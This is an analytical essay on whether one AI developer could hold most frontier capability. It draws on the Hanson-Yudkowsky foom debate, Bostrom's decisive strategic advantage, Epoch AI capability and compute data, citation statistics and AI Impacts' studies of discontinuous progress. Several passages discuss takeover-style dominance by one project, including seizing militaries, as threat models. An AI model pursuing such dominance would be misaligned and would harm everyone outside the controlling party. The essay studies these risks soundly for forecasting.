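# Could one developer hold most of frontier AI capability? Estimates from innovation, diffusion and measured leads

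## What it would mean for one developer to hold most of the frontier

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability any developer has reached at a given date. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued since at least 2008 over whether one developer could reach AGI well ahead of the others and hold a large share of the relevant capability for a significant period.

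The answer matters because a world with one dominant AI system calls for different plans than a world of many similar ones. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) that if powerful AI arrives in a sudden jump, whoever has the first one controls the whole process. Safety methods must then be ready in advance, without having been tried out, but a careful developer could apply them without first persuading a government. If capability rises gradually and in many places, there will be many opportunities to influence events but no single place from which to do it. Someone who expects one winner will care most about the competence and intentions of a few people, while someone who expects many will care more about the rules between developers.

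### Where the question came from

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI, debated on a shared blog whether an AI that improves itself could pull away from the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a rise in capability that was both local and fast, with "fast" meaning weeks or hours. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He believed Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

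In one post, Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best firm in a market gets ahead of the others. The gap widens when firms have unequal resources, when earlier wins help a firm win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices (the "lumpiness" on which much of his wider argument rests). It narrows when information leaks, when firms share standards or need each other's inputs, and when antitrust law limits the winner. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some of his own, notably "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. They disagreed mainly about how large the effects would be, and data can narrow that disagreement.

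In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this question in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other areas large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises his chapter for an online reading group. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He argues that whether such a lead would be enough with AI depends on how steeply progress accelerates near the end, because a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far less capable when the leader finishes.

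How much capability gives a decisive strategic advantage depends on the rest of the world. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough for domination in the year 1000 but might not be today. High capability is also not sufficient by itself. Grace pointed out that one AI program could do more valuable work than the rest of humanity combined while its copies served many different owners, so that no single party had the advantage. Holding most of the capability is therefore a weaker condition than being able to dominate everyone else, and evidence that a developer meets the first condition is only partial evidence that it meets the second.

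In January 2015, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, held a workshop on worlds with many competing AIs and announced the results in *Multipolar research questions* (Grace, 2015). AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* consists of participants' suggestions. One was to use contemporary software as a guide to AI by studying how far ahead the leading team tends to be, how often the lead changes, how concentrated the developers are, and how much a lead in one subsystem produces a lead overall. Another was to collect past records of lumpiness in AI, meaning variation in progress over time, since this would bear on the chance that a single project gains a substantial advantage. AI Impacts labeled both "concrete", meaning they were more likely to come with specific questions and feasible methods.

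### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Saying that a developer is ahead can mean different things. Its share of advances is the fraction of a field's innovations that it makes, weighted by size where possible. Its lead in time is how long a rival needs to reach its current level, and its lead in capability is the gap between them on some capability scale at a given date. Its share of computing power is the fraction of the world's AI chips that it owns or can use.

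A developer can make a large share of a field's advances and still have only a short lead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a field produces 100 equal-sized advances a year, of which developer A makes 40 and three rivals make 20 each. Every advance has an exclusivity period of a quarter of a year, after which the other developers have it too, through publication, leak, imitation or rediscovery. At any moment, A has 10 advances that nobody else has (a quarter of 40) and each rival has 5 of its own, so A is 5 advances ahead of each rival. But each rival eventually gets every advance in the field, so its stock grows by 100 a year and reaches A's present level in 5/100 of a year, or about 18 days.

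In this simple case, the lead in time equals the difference between the two shares (20 percentage points) multiplied by the exclusivity period. If that period grew to two years, the same developer, still with 40% of advances, would lead by almost five months. A developer's share of advances is therefore a poor guide to its lead unless we also know how quickly advances spread.

A lead in capability can be converted into a lead in time by dividing it by the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on its capability scale. The ten best models in its data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at that rate. The paper concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were probably a few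 months apart. If the whole field had been moving twice as fast, the same capability gap would have equalled about two months. The time gap is the better guide to how long others have to respond, but the capability gap is more useful for judging what a leader can do that they cannot.

Computing power is easier to count than ideas, though the result depends on whether one counts owners or users. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* ranks Google first among owners, with around 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Google's chips serve its cloud customers and other businesses as well as Google DeepMind, as Epoch AI notes, so its share of ownership overstates what goes into its frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 1.7 million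 H100-equivalents of computing power (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put this at 10% to 15% of the world's working supply at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five best-resourced frontier developers at probably under half. No developer had a majority by either count. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of use for five leading developers with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

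### How much, and for how long

"A large fraction" and "a significant period" have no agreed meaning, and the answer to the question can change with the definitions chosen. Half is one natural threshold for the fraction. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, published by AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrased a view he had heard several times, that discontinuous jumps are rare and that it is very implausible that one project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Developer A, with 40%, falls short of half every year but would pass a threshold of one quarter every year. A's share is much smaller when measured as the part of the field's whole stock of advances that A has to itself. After ten years the field has made 1,000 advances, of which A alone holds 10, or 1%.

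Thresholds tied to domination are higher still. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a guest section to Grace's post, estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He added in the comments that even this would leave it with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase (equivalent to a trillion dollars) would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A commenter objected that a project does not need half the world economy if it can take control of the right small part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Kokotajlo's title likewise points to a route to dominance that needs no sudden jump. These disagreements are about what a lead would let a developer do, so settling the size of the lead would not necessarily resolve them.

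The length of the period should be judged by what a leader could do before others catch up. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of frontier progress was about equal to the step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5. Customers would notice that difference, but it is far from enough to dominate the world. If progress sped up a great deal, a few months might contain several such steps, so a fixed number of months is a convenient but imperfect threshold.

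Any estimate needs a threshold for both the share of advances and the length of the lead. A forecaster can assign a probability to the claim that one developer makes at least half of a year's advances and leads every rival by at least twelve months, because that claim is either true or false. The probability falls as either threshold rises. Without these numbers, a definition such as "a large lead for some time" fits almost any history.

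### Effective compute, the capabilities index and heavy tails

Developers make better models by using more computation for training and by finding methods that need less computation for the same result. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training computation by the efficiency gained from better methods. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a model trained with twice its predecessor's computation and with algorithms that need half the computation for the same performance. Its effective compute is four times its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early use of the idea, estimates that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Raw computation grew 300,000-fold, and better methods account for the remaining factor of 25.

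The concept lets one compare a developer that has more chips with one that has better ideas, but it leaves out some things that matter for leads. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, lists several. A method might save a factor of two on a small model and a factor of ten on a very large one, so its value depends on who uses it. Better methods may also lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than they produce new ones. A follower could then match last year's frontier at low cost and still be far behind this year's.

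For capability itself the main scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Single benchmarks make poor yardsticks for long periods, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum. The index joins them together through models that have taken several. In the statistical model of Ho and colleagues, each AI model *m* has a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α:

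score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit better scores 73%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation includes no dates or computing power figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

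Epoch AI's index now uses 41 benchmarks. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate.

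The index reduces capability to a single number, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that there is more than one kind. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on a benchmark with images, while several of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. A developer could therefore be well ahead in one skill, perhaps the one that matters most for AGI, without a matching lead on the index. Developers can also tune models to the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and warns that they may be further behind the best closed models than they appear. A model also needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, so the index leaves out any system that its developer keeps entirely to itself.

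The last concept is the heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, very large values make up much of the total. Wealth is an example, since one billionaire in a group of a hundred people can own more than the other 99 combined. The sizes of advances in AI methods may follow a similar pattern. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains in training efficiency to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, counting gains on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 computing budgets. LSTMs are an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time, and transformers are the design behind most current language models. The paper attributes most of the remaining gains to a new balance between model size and the amount of training data.

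Heavy tails change the invented example considerably. If one of A's advances is worth 50 ordinary ones, A's lead in capability rises from 5 ordinary advances to about 55, which is more than half a year of the field's usual progress. Its lead in time stays at three months or less, because every rival has the big advance within three months. If a rival finds the big advance instead, that rival overtakes A despite making half as many advances. Counting innovations without accounting for their size can therefore identify the wrong leader.

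### What the evidence can measure

No single data set contains all four quantities. Each kind of record covers a part of the problem:

| Evidence | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of past innovations | Lumpiness, and how much of a field's progress one discovery can bring | How soon rivals had the discovery too |
| Histories of earlier technologies | Exclusivity periods | Whether AI methods stay private for as long |
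| Dates at which rivals matched an AI method or model | The speed of diffusion within AI | Methods that nobody outside has noticed |
| Capability tests over time | Leads in capability and in time, and how often the leader changes | Unreleased models, and the cause of a lead |
| Chip counts and studies of training efficiency | Shares of computing power, and gains from better methods | How much of the gain from methods is private to one developer |

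Most of these records come from years when people did nearly all of the research. A developer whose AI systems do a large part of that work could make advances faster than rivals can copy them, and past exclusivity periods would then be a poor guide to its lead.

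## Whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones

Hanson's case against a single dominant developer starts from the claim that most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances. In a March 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that a vast literature on innovation supports this, and he believed that computer science and AI had so far followed the same pattern. He accepted exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. If many teams each make some of the small advances, their capabilities should rise roughly together. The main reason Hanson could see for expecting AI progress to stay within one project was "lumpiness", where advances come in a few large packages and the team that finds one may jump far ahead of the rest.

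In March 2016, Hanson explained on Overcoming Bias why he expected AGI in particular to arrive smoothly. One innovation can transform a single product, but it makes much less difference to a nation, whose output comes from many firms. Nations therefore grow more steadily than firms. Hanson compared a program that plays Go to a product and an AGI to a nation, because an AGI would have to be competent at almost every mental task that matters to an economy. He therefore expected many teams to contribute to it. He asked people who expected one small team to get far ahead to compile a data set of software projects and show that some part of AI has larger innovations, with broader uses, than other software.

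One of his readers gave a small example. Over a year, a program that plays the board game Arimaa gained about 400 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. If "a couple" means two, the two largest changes made up about 40% of the gain and the smaller ones made up the rest, so either side of the debate could have used this example.

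### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's new Go program, AlphaGo Zero, supported his side of the debate over "foom", the debaters' word for a sudden rise in capability within one system. AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games, and was the strongest version of AlphaGo at the time. Its design was also simpler than its predecessor's, with one neural network instead of two.

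As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge to prevent rapid gains, because an AI would have to acquire it piece by piece. He also expected no single laboratory to get far ahead, because it would need components from many other companies. Yudkowsky countered the first claim by noting that AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better. On the second, he thought that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's special chips or expertise that only DeepMind had. He also stressed that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, without improving their own design. He granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed game, which makes learning by self-play possible.

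Hanson answered that one large event should barely change an estimate of how often large events happen, just as we learn little about the overall distribution of earthquakes from seeing one big earthquake. He added that two large events in a row would be stronger evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that large lumps in AI come on average either once every 20 years or once every 5 years, and that both rates seem equally likely at first. If a decade then brings exactly one lump, the probability of the faster rate barely changes, falling from 50% to 47%, because the nine years without a lump are evidence against it. If the decade brings two, the probability rises to 78%. Hanson's answer is therefore sound as long as AlphaGo Zero was the only large lump in a long period.

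Whether there has been a second one is less clear. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 were a similar case. A simple, standard transformer with a great deal of computation had beaten many specialised methods at their own tasks. I count this as a lump in results, but it is weaker evidence of a lump in private knowledge, since the design was already standard and much of the gain came from computing power.

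### Small steps that add up to a threshold

A reader of the 2018 Overcoming Bias post raised a different objection, using the first nuclear bomb as an example. The bomb combined many small improvements. None of them alone increased the largest yield anyone could produce, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. The wiki entry *Lumpiness* distinguishes two general possibilities. Small insights may each make an AI a little better, as Hanson seems to imagine. Or most of them may have no visible effect until the last missing part is in place, and capability then jumps even though no single insight was large.

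*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a case where steady progress produced such a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, close to the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes became faster over the following years, but they couldn't break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. One did so in 1919, about four times as fast as the best liner. AI could progress in the same way if a system needs several skills at once before it can do a whole job alone.

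A threshold produces a jump in capability, but the leader's advantage in time depends on how many of the necessary parts it keeps private. Suppose that AGI needs 50 insights and every developer has 49 of them. The developer that finds the last one gains a great deal at once, yet each rival is only one insight behind. If the leader has instead found ten of the 50 and kept them secret, its rivals have ten left to find or copy. The objection therefore weakens the step from "no large innovations" to "no sudden jumps", but it weakens Hanson's conclusion less than it first seems to.

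AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives an economic reason to doubt that value jumps at a threshold. If people can see that crossing a threshold will be very profitable, they will spend more to cross it, until the extra cost has used up much of the gain. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they were a huge jump in explosive power per unit of weight but not clearly one in cost-effectiveness. The argument is less reassuring about dominance than about profits, since the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, by Grace's figure, and still gave the United States a weapon no rival had.

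### Citations as a test

In a 2018 post, Hanson proposed a test that could change his mind. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if AI or machine learning research is much lumpier than other research, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. He expected to find no great difference, even for machine learning in the preceding five years.

The test relies on a regularity reported in *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008). Biologists cite each other more than mathematicians do, so raw counts from different fields are hard to compare. The paper divides each article's citations by the average for its field and year. An article with 30 citations in a field that averages 10 then gets the same score, 3, as one with 6 citations in a field that averages 2. After this rescaling, the curves for different fields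 nearly coincide and are roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Hanson took the result from a 2018 review in *Science*, which said the match holds for most disciplines.

Later work found more variation. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, concluded that many fields have fairly similar distributions but that there are too many exceptions to call the pattern universal. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) describes the claim as limited especially in fields with few citations per paper. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation models, describes a correction that makes the curves match in nearly all fields, but it needs two adjustable numbers per field, one for the scale and one for the spread. Fields therefore differ somewhat in inequality. This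 makes Hanson's test informative, because it could not have gone against him if every field had to produce the same curve.

*The skewness of computer science* (2009) partly answers this question for computer science. In its sample, the most cited 7% of journal articles received more than half of all citations, 76% of articles had fewer citations than the average, and 21% had none. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations and close to 1 when one paper has nearly all of them, was 0.73. Citations were even more unequal among conference papers.

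These numbers are close to those for other research. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) fitted a lognormal curve to citations of papers from academic institutions, with a spread of 1.29 (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm). That curve implies a Gini coefficient of about 0.64. It excludes papers without citations, and if these make up 21% of all papers, the coefficient rises to 0.71. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it gives no sign that citations were unusually concentrated in computer science journals. It also can't settle whether AI progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones, because the data are older than the methods behind current AI.

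A newer paper, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), computes a Gini coefficient of citations to computer science papers for each calendar year. It does the same for the papers' most prominent keywords, to track how much researchers concentrate on the same topics. These yearly figures can show changes within computer science, but Hanson's test also requires them for other fields, since citations could become more unequal everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI. The test also requires separate figures for machine learning and the rest of computer science.

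### What citations may miss

Hanson noted that the test could fail if researchers cite papers according to their rank within a field rather than the size of the advance. The best paper of the year would then get the most citations whether it was twice or a thousand times as important as the second best. Every field would have the same citation curve, however lumpy its real progress was. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted evidence for it.

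The *Science* review gives some reason for the worry. In the model that Hanson quotes from it, a paper's chance of a new citation grows with the number it already has, falls with age, and depends on a "fitness" that stands for the paper's appeal. Part of the inequality thus comes from researchers citing what others have cited. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made a related suggestion that the curves look alike because one kind of institution, academia, produces most of the citations. Citations may still partly reflect the size of an advance, but both points make similar curves weaker evidence of similar lumpiness.

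Citations also miss secret work, and companies and armies have reasons to hide their best results. Hanson replied that people who called recent progress lumpy were pointing to published results, so published results were enough to test their claim. That was a fair answer to the argument from AlphaGo Zero, but it does not address a developer that keeps its largest advances secret, which is the case that matters most for a long lead.

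Soon after publishing the post, Hanson added that the distribution of patent values might be more directly relevant than citations to papers. A patent's monetary value depends less on academic habits and doesn't depend on rank. Patent data would still leave out trade secrets and the many AI improvements that are never patented.

### How a few innovations can hold most of the value while most of it comes from small ones

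Hanson argues that research is not lumpy. The entry *Lumpiness* records a puzzle about what this means, since citations are very unequal in every field. Much of the confusion comes from measuring "few" and "small" against different things. An innovation can be far larger than the typical one and still be a small part of the field's total.

The fitted curve for papers makes this concrete. Suppose that the values of innovations follow a lognormal distribution with the same spread of 1.29. The table gives the shares that result, by calculation from that assumption:

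| Innovations in the field | Share of value in the top tenth | Share of value in the largest one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About half | About 10% |
| 1,000 | About half | About 3% |
| 10,000 | About half | About 0.6% |

In a field with 10,000 innovations, a tenth of them hold half of the value, but that tenth is 1,000 separate innovations, and the largest adds less than 1%. A developer would have to find hundreds of the valuable ones to make most of the progress. If there were only 100 innovations, with the same degree of inequality, a single discovery could matter a good deal. The number of steps remaining to AGI may therefore matter as much as how unequal they are.

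Real tails are somewhat heavier than the table assumes. The 2014 study of institutions found that the most cited papers depart from the lognormal curve and follow a power law, in which the frequency of papers with *c* citations falls in proportion to *c*<sup>−2.8</sup>. The top papers therefore have more citations than a lognormal curve would predict, but because the exponent is above 2, the biggest paper's share of the total still shrinks towards zero as the number of papers grows. If the exponent were below 2, one discovery could make up a large share of the total, however large the field. Evidence that AI innovations have such a tail would support the view that AI is exceptional much more strongly than evidence of inequality alone.

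One developer could also come to hold most of the capability without any large innovation. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, February 2019), Hanson distinguishes the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks. The post discusses a report by Eric Drexler, who expected powerful AI to consist of many specialised services, often from separate firms. Critics replied that one large system trained to do everything might work better than many parts joined together. If they are right, small advances from across the field would end up in a few large products, whose owners might hold much of the capability without having discovered much of it. Hanson thought the critics gave too little weight to the history of business and software, where people have often overestimated how easy it is to build huge firms and large programs without internal structure.

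### Jumps in past technologies

Records of technologies' performance avoid the problems of citations. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a jump of 95 years.

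AI Impacts recorded jumps equal to more than 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and classed those of more than 100 years as large. It also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, because many old records are sparse or noisy.

| | Jumps of more than 10 years | Jumps of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps found | 88 | 39 |
| Clear departures from the trend | 20 | 14 |
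| Trends with at least one clear departure (out of 38) | 16 | 12 |

Ten events account for the 14 large, clear jumps, since one event can affect several trends. They include the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858 (more than 2,000 years of progress in the speed of short messages), the first nuclear weapons (about 7,000 years in explosive power per unit of weight) and a superconductor discovered in 1987 (140 years in the highest working temperature). Large, clear jumps contributed an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% in trends that had at least one.

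The 14% figure is probably the best single piece of evidence here for Hanson's view. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps should account for a smaller share of progress in an ordinary trend. Even in the trends it selected, most progress came outside the jumps. But Grace also wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

Many of the jumps were in features that are only part of what makes a product useful. The 16 trends in such features, which include ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of some 400 years of progress, but it lost money for years until its owners sold it. A developer could likewise make a large jump on one AI benchmark without a comparable gain in how useful its system is.

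Another of Grace's observations counts against the earthquake analogy. At a glance, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the temperature record for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. If the relationship is real, a large jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards, whereas Hanson, in his answer, treats a jump as one more draw from a fixed distribution. Grace called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

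The study includes two trends from AI, and neither had a jump of more than 10 years' progress. The best chess programs improved so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point about four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the contest had just two earlier years for comparison.

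AI Impacts' 10-year threshold is very high for judging one developer's lead. A developer that suddenly got four years ahead of the trend would have an enormous advantage, but the study would not have counted that jump. The study is good evidence that jumps worth a century are rare, but much weaker evidence about jumps worth one to five years, which would be enough to put one AI developer well ahead of the others.

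### Whether AGI would be an exception

A low rate of jumps in other technologies would matter less if there were good reasons to think AGI is different. AI Impacts reviewed eleven such reasons in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* and found none convincing, though it called the question open and noted that many thinkers disagree.

One argument for a large step is that intelligence may be simple. If a single algorithm is most of what AGI needs, discovering it could bring huge progress at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. It asked for both strong reasons to believe that intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

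Another argument for large steps comes from evolution. Humans are far more successful than other apes, although the two lines separated recently by evolutionary standards, so a small change in brains seems to have made a very large difference. AI Impacts objected that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are now good at, such as science. If it had been, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains might have had abilities only somewhat below ours. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

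AI Impacts was firmest in rejecting the argument that running many copies of the first AGI would suddenly increase the world's intelligence. All software can be copied, and the copies normally replace a slightly worse program that was already running everywhere. Copying can therefore enlarge a jump that has another cause, but it can hardly cause one. AI Impacts had not investigated whether AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that plays several games, was a jump. It said that one substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure people had already been trying to improve, would make it expect more of them.

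AI Impacts judged jumps to be extremely rare on a page it wrote early in its investigation, when it had verified around five jumps of more than 10 years' progress. By April 2020, Grace counted 15 clear ones. The page's replies to individual arguments do not depend on the exact number, but several argue that if a given factor caused jumps, we would see more of them. Those replies are somewhat weaker now.

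*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that most technologies improve gradually because they combine many smaller inventions and work tolerably well without some of them, as early guns did. Jumps happen when a technology does not work at all until every part is present, or when so few people are working on it that one team can make several breakthroughs in a row. The Wright brothers benefited from both conditions. AI does not meet the second, because its economic value has attracted many competitors. The essay leaves open whether AI meets the first, which depends on what intelligence requires.

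### How lumpy progress in AI methods has been

Studies of training efficiency measure the size of steps in AI progress more directly than citations or analogies do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that the switch from LSTMs to transformers brought 72% of the gains. They began with a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes they tested saved less than a factor of 2. Because the improvements overlapped, together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, not the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

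Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Extended to the much larger training runs of 2023, their results divide up as follows:

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Reduction in computation needed | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
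| New balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The three factors multiply to roughly 3,360, and the shares are again measured on a logarithmic scale. By this account, two changes out of many brought 88% of the progress in AI methods, which makes that progress much lumpier than Hanson's general pattern would suggest.

An earlier estimate is much lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used statistics on 230 published models, 103 of them transformers, and credited the transformer with a gain of about 7-fold. That is around 20% of the total progress it estimated over nine years, or nearly two years of progress at the average pace. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of 60-fold from the same work, which would be about 41%. The transformer's share therefore ranges from a fifth, which is already large for one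 idea, to nearly three quarters, depending on the method and the size of the training run.

The highest estimate needs some caution because the 352-fold gain is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters, tiny by the standards of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the key number in the extrapolation by 25%, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. But for other kinds of improvement, including better training data and the reasoning models that came after 2023, they took most figures from earlier papers or left them out. The 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study is also 6.5 times their total, and they say that many small innovations they didn't count may explain part of the gap.

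Their results also suggest why one large innovation could look like steady progress. They estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute and 352-fold at 2023 levels. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the gain from this single invention kept rising. A plot of efficiency over time would look fairly smooth, and someone reading it might conclude that many small innovations had produced the gains.

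How many years of progress this step represents depends heavily on the rate of progress used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain averages about 2.1-fold a year. At that pace, the transformer's 77-fold advantage in 2017 equals about six years of progress, which is below AI Impacts' threshold of 10. But that average includes the transformer. Without it, the remaining gains come to about 1.23-fold a year, and the same advantage equals roughly 20 years. Either would have been a very large lead for a developer that could keep the transformer to itself.

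An idea whose benefit grows with computation favours developers with large budgets, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. Such an idea may also look unremarkable, or even slightly harmful, in a small experiment, so the team that first tries it may not recognise its value. A small laboratory could discover the next transformer and gain little from it, while a rival with more chips uses the same idea to move ahead.

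## How long inventors kept earlier technologies to themselves

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, so nobody found out how long the company could have kept it private. Older technologies offer more evidence about how long inventors can keep a technology to themselves. Rivals can discover the idea independently or get it from the inventor through spies, former employees or a product they can take apart. Sociologists have mostly studied independent discovery, while economists have mostly studied leaks and imitation.

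### Independent discovery

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at around the same time. According to Kelly (2010), Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. In some cases, including the liquefaction of oxygen and the electrolysis of aluminium, Kelly reports that the separate discoveries came within about a month of each other. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it.

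In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", his word for discoveries that several people make independently. He thought "singletons", which only one person makes, needed a special explanation, rather than multiples.

Some of Merton's evidence came from unpublished work. Henry Cavendish showed in the early 1770s that electric force falls with the square of distance, and in 1781 he found what is now Ohm's law, but he left both results in his notes. Coulomb published the first in 1785, about 12 years after Cavendish found it, and Ohm published the second in 1827, 46 years after. Other people did make the same discoveries, which supports Merton, but these cases also show that an inevitable discovery can stay with one person for decades.

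In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, a paper on patents, Lemley (2011) similarly argued that two or more independent teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. Lemley also cited evidence that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers.

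Lemley's critics at IPWatchdog (2011), a patent law website, objected that he relied on historical articles without establishing that the cases were real inventions or were simultaneous. His account of the steamboat gives this objection some support. He cites a book that names eight inventors, but he says Robert Fulton's patent came decades after other claimants'. A historian may reasonably treat inventions a few decades apart as products of the same period, but in AI a gap that long would be an enormous lead.

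### A formula for rediscovery

Suppose that *n* rivals are looking for an idea that one developer already has, and that each would find it at a constant rate of *r* per year. If they work independently and nothing leaks, then on average the first of them finds it after

expected exclusivity period = 1/(*nr*)

If *n* rivals search independently and each finds the idea at a rate of *r* per year, together they find it at a rate of *nr* per year. The average wait until one of them finds it is 1/(*nr*) years, and the probability that none of them has found it after *t* years is e<sup>−*nrt*</sup>.

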